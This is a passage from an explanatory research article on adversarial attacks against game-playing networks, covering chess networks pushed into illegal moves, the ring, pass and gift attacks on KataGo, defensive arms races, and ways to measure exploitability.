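For the positions the program returned to, average regret fell from 0.655 to 0.296 in 9×9 Go, from 0.828 to 0.638 in 10×10 Othello and from 0.848 to 0.657 in 11×11 Hex, so the program did not fully master them. Some of that fall would probably have happened without any learning, because a position is added to the list after an unusually surprising game, and the next game from it is likely to be less surprising.

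### Steering chess networks into illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested how different training data affect a network's resistance to an opponent that looks for its mistakes, whereas the experiments above measured strength in ordinary games or puzzles. They trained networks with 86 million parameters to continue lists of chess moves, as a language model continues text. The networks had to learn the rules only from the games.

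An attacker then played White against each network, making only legal moves. For each possible move, it calculated how much probability the network would give to illegal replies, and it chose the move that made this highest. The attack succeeded if the network made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. Each test began with an opening from the network's own training data:

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Attacks that succeeded |
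|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 96.34% | 100% |
| 2 million random games | 99.14% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random games | 99.86% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 96.40% | 100% |
| 8 million games by Stockfish against other programs | 99.77% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human games from the website Lichess | 99.85% | 48.1% |

A network that makes a legal move more than 99.8% of the time in ordinary games can still fail almost every time against this attacker. More data helped, but the kind of data mattered too. The network trained on 8 million Stockfish games was much harder to attack than the one trained on 10 million random games, although the two had similar records in ordinary play.

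The Lichess network's resistance depended partly on familiar openings. A slightly simpler attack succeeded in about 39% of games that began with openings from the training data, 67% of games that began with 10 random legal moves by each player, and 86% of games that began with 30 each. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on sensible games tends to choose sensible moves, which keep the game in familiar positions. It can therefore appear to have learned the rules when it has learned them only for those positions.

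Some networks also failed when games went on longer than any they were trained on. The training games lasted at most 150 moves, and these networks were fairly reliable up to that point and then suddenly began to fail, even though the rules of chess don't change there. This happened particularly with networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained to predict every legal move instead of just the one played.

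Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain these failures, since a short program can list the legal moves in any position. The results therefore support the coverage argument more than the capacity argument. They don't carry over directly to Go programs, which use search, learn from their own games and can choose only legal moves.

### Mistakes that better sampling can miss

None of these experiments shows that a network can never learn rare positions. Ruoss and colleagues, and later Tsai and colleagues, made a network of fixed size play much better by changing which positions it trained on, so its size was not what had limited its play. But no method removed all the mistakes, and nobody in these studies trained an opponent to exploit the improved Go or Connect Four agents.

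The self-play methods can also miss a mistake that both copies of the program share. If the program wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe and neither copy considers the move that kills it, the group survives and the position's regret stays close to zero, so returning to that position would just confirm the error.

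## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo's self-play had a shared mistake of this kind for years. The program misjudged groups of stones that loop back on themselves. Wu, who posts on a Go forum as lightvector, recalled in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that people first noticed this in about 2020 or 2021. Wu tested two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and they misjudged such groups too. Despite further self-play, KataGo's strongest network of June 2022 still had the weakness, and researchers then trained a program that could exploit it to win.

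### Two ways to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers froze a 40-block KataGo network and trained a 6-block network to beat it. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It learned only from its own moves in games against the frozen KataGo, and when it read ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started with random parameters and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against an earlier version without search. As its win rate rose, they moved on to later versions and more search.

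The first adversary to come out of this exploited the way a game ends. Under the rules that KataGo used, the game is over when both players pass, and an area doesn't count as a player's territory if it contains any enemy stones, however hopeless. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's area. KataGo passed without removing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games after only 20.4 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of KataGo's own. (A GPU-day here is a day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip.)

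The researchers fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The patched version was about as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when each used 2,048 visits. They then trained a second adversary against the patched version. This adversary learned to capture large rings of stones, and KataGo never beat it without search.

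This time search made little difference. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human, the unpatched version lost 97.3% of its games. With 10 million visits it still lost 72%. If each program plays both colours equally often, perfect play would average zero, so the result at 4,096 visits means KataGo's exploitability, averaged over the two colours, was at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

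The adversary loses to amateurs, although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against them. Those rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs should almost never beat either one.

The vulnerability extended beyond KataGo's code. At about the same time, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

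### How the ring attack works

In Go, stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. The attack goes like this:

1. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring, which researchers call a cyclic group.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
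4. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties. KataGo could save it by capturing the small group inside, but plays elsewhere.
5. The adversary fills the last liberty and takes the whole ring off the board.

*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo passes up many chances to save its stones, and that many moves after its position has become hopeless, its estimate still shows it winning. The adversary captures so many stones that it won six sample games against the patched KataGo without search by between 106.5 and 137.5 points.

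In the Go Magic interview, Wu suggests that the network relies on rules of thumb that fail for rings. One concerns eyes, the empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two real eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it, since the opponent can then cut off some of the stones around the eye. But in a ring, those stones are also connected through the rest of the ring. A group can therefore survive with two eyes that both look false, a shape Go players call a two-headed dragon. Wu says that people also get this wrong at first, but usually learn it quickly once somebody explains it.

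Search probably helps so little because the capture usually lies too many moves ahead for it to reach.

Strong human players learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and used it to beat several superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, later reproduced attacks on the defended programs by hand.

### Adding ring positions to self-play

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. As online players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, the developers added those too, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

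This worked well against the attack that KataGo had trained on. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without search. But the researchers then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of games when the network searched with 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes tests of this defence, after a longer run, and of two other defences. The original adversary's win rate against the defended KataGo had dropped to 0%, but fine-tuning the adversary raised it back to 92%, using 8% of the compute used to train the defended program. The paper's introduction gives the 92% figure without the number of visits, and the attack was weaker when KataGo searched more. Against the December 2023 network, a fine-tuned ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

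The researchers also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned to attack rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network playing at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits needed for superhuman play. Its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones and needs to capture one stone in return. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo loses. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, calls the gift inexplicable. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.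 A human player would connect the stones. KataGo probably makes this mistake partly because the superko rule almost never changes the best move, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games. The refutation is only two or three moves long, which would explain why more search protects against the gift attack better than against the ring.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the researchers had a new target and trained another adversary, which built a bigger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

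### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, starting with KataGo's June 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each round, the researchers first fine-tuned the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they fine-tuned the adversary against the new defender.

Each new defender soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It was also robust to all the earlier adversaries, including the original one, though *Beyond the Board* (2024) notes that this robustness did not carry over to new adversaries. The defenders rarely reached a 100% win rate, even against opponents that play very weak Go.

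The ninth adversary beat the final defender in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training took 26% as much compute as the defender's. Both figures include the compute used for all the earlier adversaries, since the defender needed them as well.

In three of the rounds, the adversary did fairly badly against the defender it was supposed to beat. The ninth adversary beat those three defenders, so the earlier results did not show that the defence was working. The researchers conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

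A fairer test uses an attacker that took no part in the arms race. The researchers took the early checkpoint that had led to the gift attack and trained it against the final defender. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's compute. It had learned another ring attack, in a different style. *Iterated adversarial training* describes how it first gets the defender to form bamboo joints, pairs of stones with two empty points between them, which are strong connections in ordinary games. In one sample game, a large ring has grown out of these joints by move 102. The researchers named the attack after "atari", the Go term for a group with one liberty left, because the adversary leaves many of its own stones in that state.

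The atari attack failed against deeper search, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Another new adversary, which started from the original ring attack, won 91% of games at 512 visits but also failed at high visits. By contrast, once the original adversary could beat the undefended network at low visits, it quickly learned to do so at high visits. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo harder to attack, but the ninth adversary could still beat it.

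### A different kind of network

All the programs that had lost to the ring attack used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. This design was an obvious possible cause, because a network that evaluates groups piece by piece might fail when a group's safety depends on the other side of the board.

The researchers tested this in the third defence by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, in which every point can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. It won two of its three games against professionals, and *Vision transformer* rates it just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits.

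The transformer also misjudged rings, even on an 11×11 board. Playing at 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had not trained against it. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% to a fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned adversary had used more than four times as much compute as the transformer, mostly in its original training against KataGo.

Networks that mix convolutional and transformer blocks may resist the attack better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two 10-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had a transformer block after every two or three convolutional ones. Each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70%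 of games and the mixed one in 24%. But both networks were small, the adversary was old, and nobody trained a new one against the mixed network.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu is slightly more optimistic about the defences than the win rates suggest. In the Go Magic interview, he says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it once misjudged, because of the examples added by hand, but he still calls the underlying problem unsolved. Capturing races alone can vary in how many liberties each side has, whether liberties are shared, and how large the eyes are, and they can involve three or four groups at once. Any of these variations can occur together with a ring, and Wu expects there will always be some combination on which the network fails.

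The interview appeared before KataGo adopted transformers, its biggest recent change. According to the KataGo site, the first official release with transformer support came in July 2026, and self-play began to switch to transformers at the end of August. The site describes the transformer models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, but its updates don't mention ring attacks. The vision transformer's failure is a reason not to assume the new design has removed the weakness.

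KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received two handicap stones and extra time in an official match against KataGo in 2026. Shin won two of the three games, apparently without using a ring attack.

### What the attacks imply for the three arguments

The capacity argument fits these results badly. A novice can learn the defence from one sentence, which is to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The inner group usually has few liberties and no good way to escape, so an amateur can do this almost every time. A network that plays superhuman Go should have enough capacity to represent that rule. The arms race also shows that the same 40-block network could learn to beat any one of the adversaries with a little more training.

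The final defender, however, was weaker than the original network at ordinary Go, losing 66% of their games at 4,096 visits each. Perhaps the new knowledge displaced some of the old, as the capacity argument predicts. But the defender had also played almost a fifth of its recent games against weak and eccentric opponents, and the researchers had been willing from the start to give up some strength. KataGo's main training run included far fewer attack positions, and its networks kept getting stronger.

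Wu's point about endless combinations concerns how the network learns. If it learns combinations more or less one by one, it will run out of examples, and perhaps eventually parameters.

The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, which fits the coverage argument. Wu's remark that rings are very rare in the training data supports this, as does the fact that adding examples of an attack to that data helped the programs resist the same attack.

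Two findings complicate that explanation. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games still lost to the ring 70% of the time, so self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, which would make rarity the common cause. The harder problem is that the final defender in the arms race had trained against rings for nine rounds and still misjudged new ones. The nine adversaries' rings differed in size, location and, above all, the shape of the group inside. To a human player these differences are subtle and hardly affect how to defend. Missing data explains the failures only if the network also generalises poorly from one ring to the next.

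According to the geometric argument, mistakes lie close to almost every position. The adversaries found mistakes that were farther away, and usually had to build one kind of shape, a ring, over many moves before KataGo went wrong. The argument fits better among ring positions, where a defender can be right about one ring and wrong about another that looks nearly the same to a person.

KataGo's mistakes may also be more varied than the attacks suggest. Most of the adversaries were fine-tuned from the original ring attack or one of its descendants, so they would be expected to attack rings. Of the four trained without starting from a ring attack, two ended up attacking rings (the original and the atari attack) and two found other weaknesses (the passing trick and the gift). Training also doesn't reward an adversary for finding a second weakness once it can win with the first. Still, the atari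 adversary found the ring weakness independently, and unrelated programs share it, so the weakness is not just a product of how the researchers trained their adversaries.

### Whether the defences were too small

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two ways to read the original attack. KataGo's concepts might be almost right, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that a new adversary can always find a new exploit, however many the developers fix. The later experiments were partly meant to find out which reading is correct, but supporters of the first can argue that the defences were too weak to settle the question.

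KataGo's developers devoted well under 1% of self-play games to attack positions. The arms race used a much larger share, but only briefly. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender against them, which suggests that all nine rounds of defence together used only 300 to 400 GPU-days, compared with 21,681 for the original network. The adversaries the defender trained against also all descended from a single attack.

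The attacks did become more expensive, at least if they were to work against deep search:

| Victim | Attack | Attacker's GPU-days | Share of victim's compute | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 2,223 | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 3,378 | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | 91% | – | – |
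| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 4,476 | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 3,671 | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | Atari | 1,401 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring | 2,632 | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The GPU-days include training any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. Dashes mark combinations with no figure in the main results.

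Some attacks on defended versions of KataGo still won often at 65,536 visits, but they took 1.7 to 3.3 times as much compute as the original attack. The gift and atari attacks took less compute but did much worse once KataGo searched more. None of the attacks on defended versions matched the original, which still won 72% of games at 10 million visits.

An adversary's win rate below 50% doesn't strictly prove that a program is exploitable. If the adversary plays each colour half the time, it could in principle win only when it has the colour that wins under perfect play. That is a technicality here, because the ninth adversary plays very weak Go and the defender should beat it every time.

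The results haven't steadily favoured the defenders, however. KataGo's network of May 2024 had trained for longer than that of December 2023, and on more kinds of attack, but it lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits to its attacker, compared with 27% for the earlier network. The two faced different adversaries, so the later network was not necessarily weaker, but five more months of training against attacks had still left it exploitable.

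*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that training against enough different attacks might produce a fully robust program, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. The bottleneck is finding those attacks, so the paper proposes faster ways to train varied adversaries. It also suggests training against a population of opponents instead of a single copy, and letting the defender keep learning while someone attacks it, which would remove the frozen target that all of these attacks relied on.

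### What six networks can show about "always"

All six victims in the table lost a substantial share of games to an opponent that plays Go badly. The six are not independent samples from a larger class of networks. Four come from KataGo's main training run, and the nine-round defender started as a copy of one of those. Only the vision transformer began from scratch, and it learned from self-play with the same kind of search. If the six were independent, the results would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that attackers can win a substantial share of games against at least 61% of the class (0.61^6 is about 0.05).

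The failed defences are stronger evidence than their number suggests, because Go is a favourable setting for a defence. The attacker can only make legal moves, and in principle a program need not sacrifice any strength to play well against every opponent. The defenders also knew what kind of attack to expect, and a novice can learn to stop it. If ordinary training methods reliably closed known gaps, they should have closed this one.

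Even so, successful attacks on individual networks cannot prove that every network has a gap that an opponent could feasibly find, and a single network without one would refute that claim. KataGo's transformers are the obvious next networks to test, since they are stronger than any of the six and nobody appears to have published an attack on them as of early December 2026.

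## What it costs to find a gap, and what a failed search shows

Opponents, like networks, have limited computing power, and a network will never lose a game because of a gap that no opponent can find. Someone could therefore accept that every network has gaps and still deny that they matter.

Exploitability doesn't account for how hard it is to find a winning reply. Suppose Alice sends Bob a whole number greater than 1, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. Every such number has prime factors, so Bob always has a winning reply, which makes Alice as exploitable as a player can be. But there is no publicly known fast way to factor very large numbers, so in practice Alice would win. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) makes this precise by reducing the payoffs as the players spend time computing. If factoring is easy on average, Bob still always wins. If it isn't, there are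 equilibria in which Alice gets a large payoff.

### Searching for a line that wins

Fixing one player's policy leaves the other with a search problem. If a Go program always answers the same moves in the same way, the attacker's moves alone decide the result. If the attacker makes 75 moves, with about 250 choices for each, there are around 10^180 possible sequences. The attacker needs only one that wins, and anyone can check it by replaying the game.

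Because a winning line is quick to check, this puzzle is in NP when games are reasonably short. A version of Nim shows that it can also be as hard as any problem in NP. The game starts with n + 1 pairs of piles, with two objects in each pile, and the opponent moves first. The program can win by copying each of the opponent's moves in the other pile of the same pair.

The copying program can be given a trapdoor. In each of the first n pairs, the opponent's first move counts as "no" if it takes one object and "yes" if it takes two. If these n answers satisfy a given list of 3SAT conditions while the last pair is still untouched, the program makes a losing move. Otherwise it keeps copying. An opponent can beat this program only by finding answers that satisfy the conditions, so a fast general method for finding best responses would also solve 3SAT quickly, and 3SAT is NP-complete.

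The attacker may still have an easier job than the builder. Judging positions in generalized Hex is PSPACE-complete, whereas beating one fixed Hex program that doesn't randomise is in NP, which most theorists think is a smaller class. If the program does randomise, the attacker loses this advantage in the worst case, because the random moves act like an unpredictable environment. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* reports that deciding whether a good plan exists in such an environment is PSPACE-complete for plans of polynomial length and EXPTIME-complete in general.

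These results describe the worst case, in which someone has hidden the gap on purpose. Ordinary training doesn't push a network toward mistakes this hard to find, and KataGo's mistakes about rings were common enough that people noticed them before anyone trained an adversary.

A way to find best responses with little compute would help builders as well as attackers. Fortnow and colleagues use a learning rule in which a player keeps a weight on every strategy. In each round, the player faces a best response to the current mix and reduces the weights of the strategies that did badly against it. With n strategies and payoffs from 0 to 1, the average mix after T rounds is within 3√(ln n / T) of optimal. For the 200-megabyte networks considered earlier, ln n is about 1.1 × 10^9, so guaranteeing a mix within 0.05 of optimal takes about 4 × 10^12 rounds, whereas the arms race against KataGo had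 nine. Fewer rounds than the guarantee requires might be enough in practice.

### Training an exploiter

In practice, researchers look for gaps by training an approximate best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, introduced a general method for this, and Timbers, Bard and colleagues published a revised version in 2022. It adapts AlphaZero as follows:

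1. If the game has hidden information, such as cards, the exploiter calculates how likely each possibility is, given the target's policy and the game so far. It then picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities.
2. The exploiter searches forward from there. On its own turns it uses a formula like AlphaZero's, and on the target's turns it takes a move from the target's policy.
3. After repeating these steps many times, the exploiter chooses a move based on the number of visits, and the real target replies.

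The exploiter's network evaluates new positions and learns from its games as AlphaZero's does. The main difference is in the search. An ordinary search models an opponent who finds good replies, so it rejects a move with an obvious refutation. The exploiter's search uses the target's own replies, so it can choose a move that would be bad against other opponents.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in games where they could calculate an exact best response. Against a player who moves at random, the exploiter gained 95% to 100% of what the best response would in Connect Four, Leduc (a small version of poker), Goofspiel (a bidding game) and small maps of Scotland Yard, and 90% in limit Texas hold'em. It also gained about 95% or more against much better strategies for Goofspiel and the small Scotland Yard maps.

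An exact calculation, where it is possible, is far faster than training an exploiter. In the 2020 tests, the calculation took 30 microseconds for a policy in Leduc poker, while training the exploiter took 150 seconds, 5 million times as long. Each of the 2022 experiments, which included Go, used roughly 130 of Google's specialised AI chips.

### Exact measurements in larger games

By 2025, researchers could calculate exploitability exactly in much larger games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released programs that do this for five games with hidden information. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information states, which are the situations a player can tell apart. The calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, so they could compare 7,000 training runs.

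In one of the games, Dark Hex on a 3×3 board, players can't see each other's stones. PSRO, a method that repeatedly trains a best response to a mix of earlier networks and adds it to the mix, found a Nash equilibrium in several of its runs there, so those trained networks were provably unexploitable. The same method did poorly in most of the other games, and a nine-cell board is tiny compared with Go.

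Larger games still require trained exploiters. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) trained ten exploiters for each seat in Goofspiel with 13 cards, gave each one 3,000 training steps, and tested each over 100,000 games. They then added the best results for the two seats. By this measure, exploitability was 0.356 for the learning algorithm alone and 0.168 with their method. Head-to-head games between the two agents showed no difference, so they missed the improvement. Holeček and Lisý warn that these figures are lower bounds on exploitability and are comparable only with others from the same training budget. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) gives the same warning about an exploiter trained against Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker.

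Some newer exploiters do not need separate training for every target. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak players and let it use earlier hands to adapt. The agent also exploited weak players unlike those in the pool, without doing worse against equilibrium play. *StratFormer* (2026) describes another adaptive agent, tested in a game small enough to compute exact best responses. Even the least exploitable opponent it faced had an exploitability of 0.15, so these tests don't show whether such agents can find narrow gaps.

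Language models may reduce the effort of the search even further. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had models write and revise game-playing programs, which the system tested against a frozen opponent. Once the programs beat that opponent reliably, the best program became the next opponent. They aimed for strong general play, but the same loop could reward programs for exploiting a single target.

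### When an attack fails

An exploiter that beats a program shows that the program is exploitable by at least the margin of the win. If the exploiter fails, either the program has no gap or the exploiter missed it, and in several failed searches the exploiter had missed a gap.

In 2020, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against a chess agent at several stages of the agent's training. The exploiter beat the version from 50,000 training steps but not those from 100,000 steps or more. The later versions were still far from perfect, since even the final agent with search could beat only the lower levels of the chess program Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

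They solved a similar problem in Go by making the target stronger in stages. Their exploiter first attacked two AlphaZero agents that used 800 search steps per move, and won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. It then trained against versions with 1 search step, then 10, and so on up to 800, and its win rate rose to around 90%. (The 65% mentioned earlier, from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, is for the full 800 steps.) The agent that lost 40% of games to the first attack won about 77% of its games against the other agent, so neither their games against each other nor a first attack would have been a safe way to choose between them.

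Poker shows even more clearly how much the result depends on the attack. The trained exploiter won 1.26 big blinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong no-limit program. Local best response, the much simpler attack that DeepStack resisted, had earlier won 4.02 from the original when researchers restricted it to checking and calling in the first two rounds, but at most 0.76 without that restriction. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 on average, so the unrestricted attack made Slumbot look about as exploitable as that player, when it was actually more than five times as exploitable.

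A failed search is more reassuring if the same search usually finds gaps that exist. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer is 90% sure a program has a gap. If the search finds 80% of such gaps, a failure should reduce the engineer's confidence to 64%. If it finds only 10%, confidence should fall only to 89%.

Researchers could estimate that success rate by planting known gaps in copies of a strong program and counting how many the attack finds. The simple players in the poker tests served a similar purpose, but a player who always folds is too easy to exploit to show much about how well an attack finds narrow gaps. Planted gaps should be about as rare and as deep as the gaps researchers worry about. Using several random seeds and starting points also helps, since some runs can get stuck when others don't.

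### Measuring how hard a program is to beat

Exact exploitability is the right measure of a program's worst case, but it doesn't show how hard the program is to beat. In Leduc poker, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a rough approximation of equilibrium play has 1.01. Timbers and colleagues found that their exploiter took longer to learn to beat the second strategy, as expected given its greater complexity.

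The computing an attacker uses can therefore measure robustness, either as a total or as a share of the computing used to train the victim. The share shows whether attackers are keeping up with builders, but it can mislead when the victim is small, as with the vision transformer, whose attacker had used more than four times as much computing as the victim. Neither figure reflects how hard a gap is to use again once it has been found. The ring attack took thousands of GPU-days to find, but people then learned to play it by hand.

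That suggests another measure, the minimum skill needed to beat a program, where skill means strength against ordinary opponents. It is very low for the 2022 version of KataGo, because the adversary that beat it loses to amateurs. This measure separates a program that loses only to near-perfect play from one with a gap that weak opponents can exploit. But ratings depend on the pool of players, and a weak player who has memorised one winning line can beat a program without understanding why.

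Both measures depend on the best attack found so far. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the resources or skill needed to exploit a program, and a later attack may lower that limit. An estimate of a program's robustness can therefore fall even though the program has not changed.

### One set of programs, several answers

Whether exploitability "vanishes with compute" depends on how it is measured. All the figures in this table are invented. Each of the three programs plays the winning colour, always gives the same reply to the same moves, and has at least one losing line. The search for a losing line is treated as a series of independent random tries, so doubling the compute doubles the number of tries.

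| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost (GPU-days) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Exact exploitability (maximum 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a 100-GPU-day search finds a losing line | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| Search cost for a 50% chance (GPU-days) | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| That cost as a share of training cost | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

An attacker limited to 100 GPU-days becomes less and less likely to find a winning line as the programs get more training. Someone who tested each program with one search of that size would probably report that C is safe. But exact exploitability is the same for all three programs, because each loses every game to an opponent who knows the right line. Attacks also take a shrinking share of the compute used for training, since each tenfold increase in training compute raises the compute needed for the search only fivefold.

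The fixed budget is the relevant measure if the likely attackers are hobbyists whose resources stay the same. If they are rival companies whose computing grows as fast as the builder's, the share matters more, and C is the easiest of the three for them to beat. If someone publishes a losing line for C that a club player can memorise, the amount of computing needed to find that line no longer protects C.
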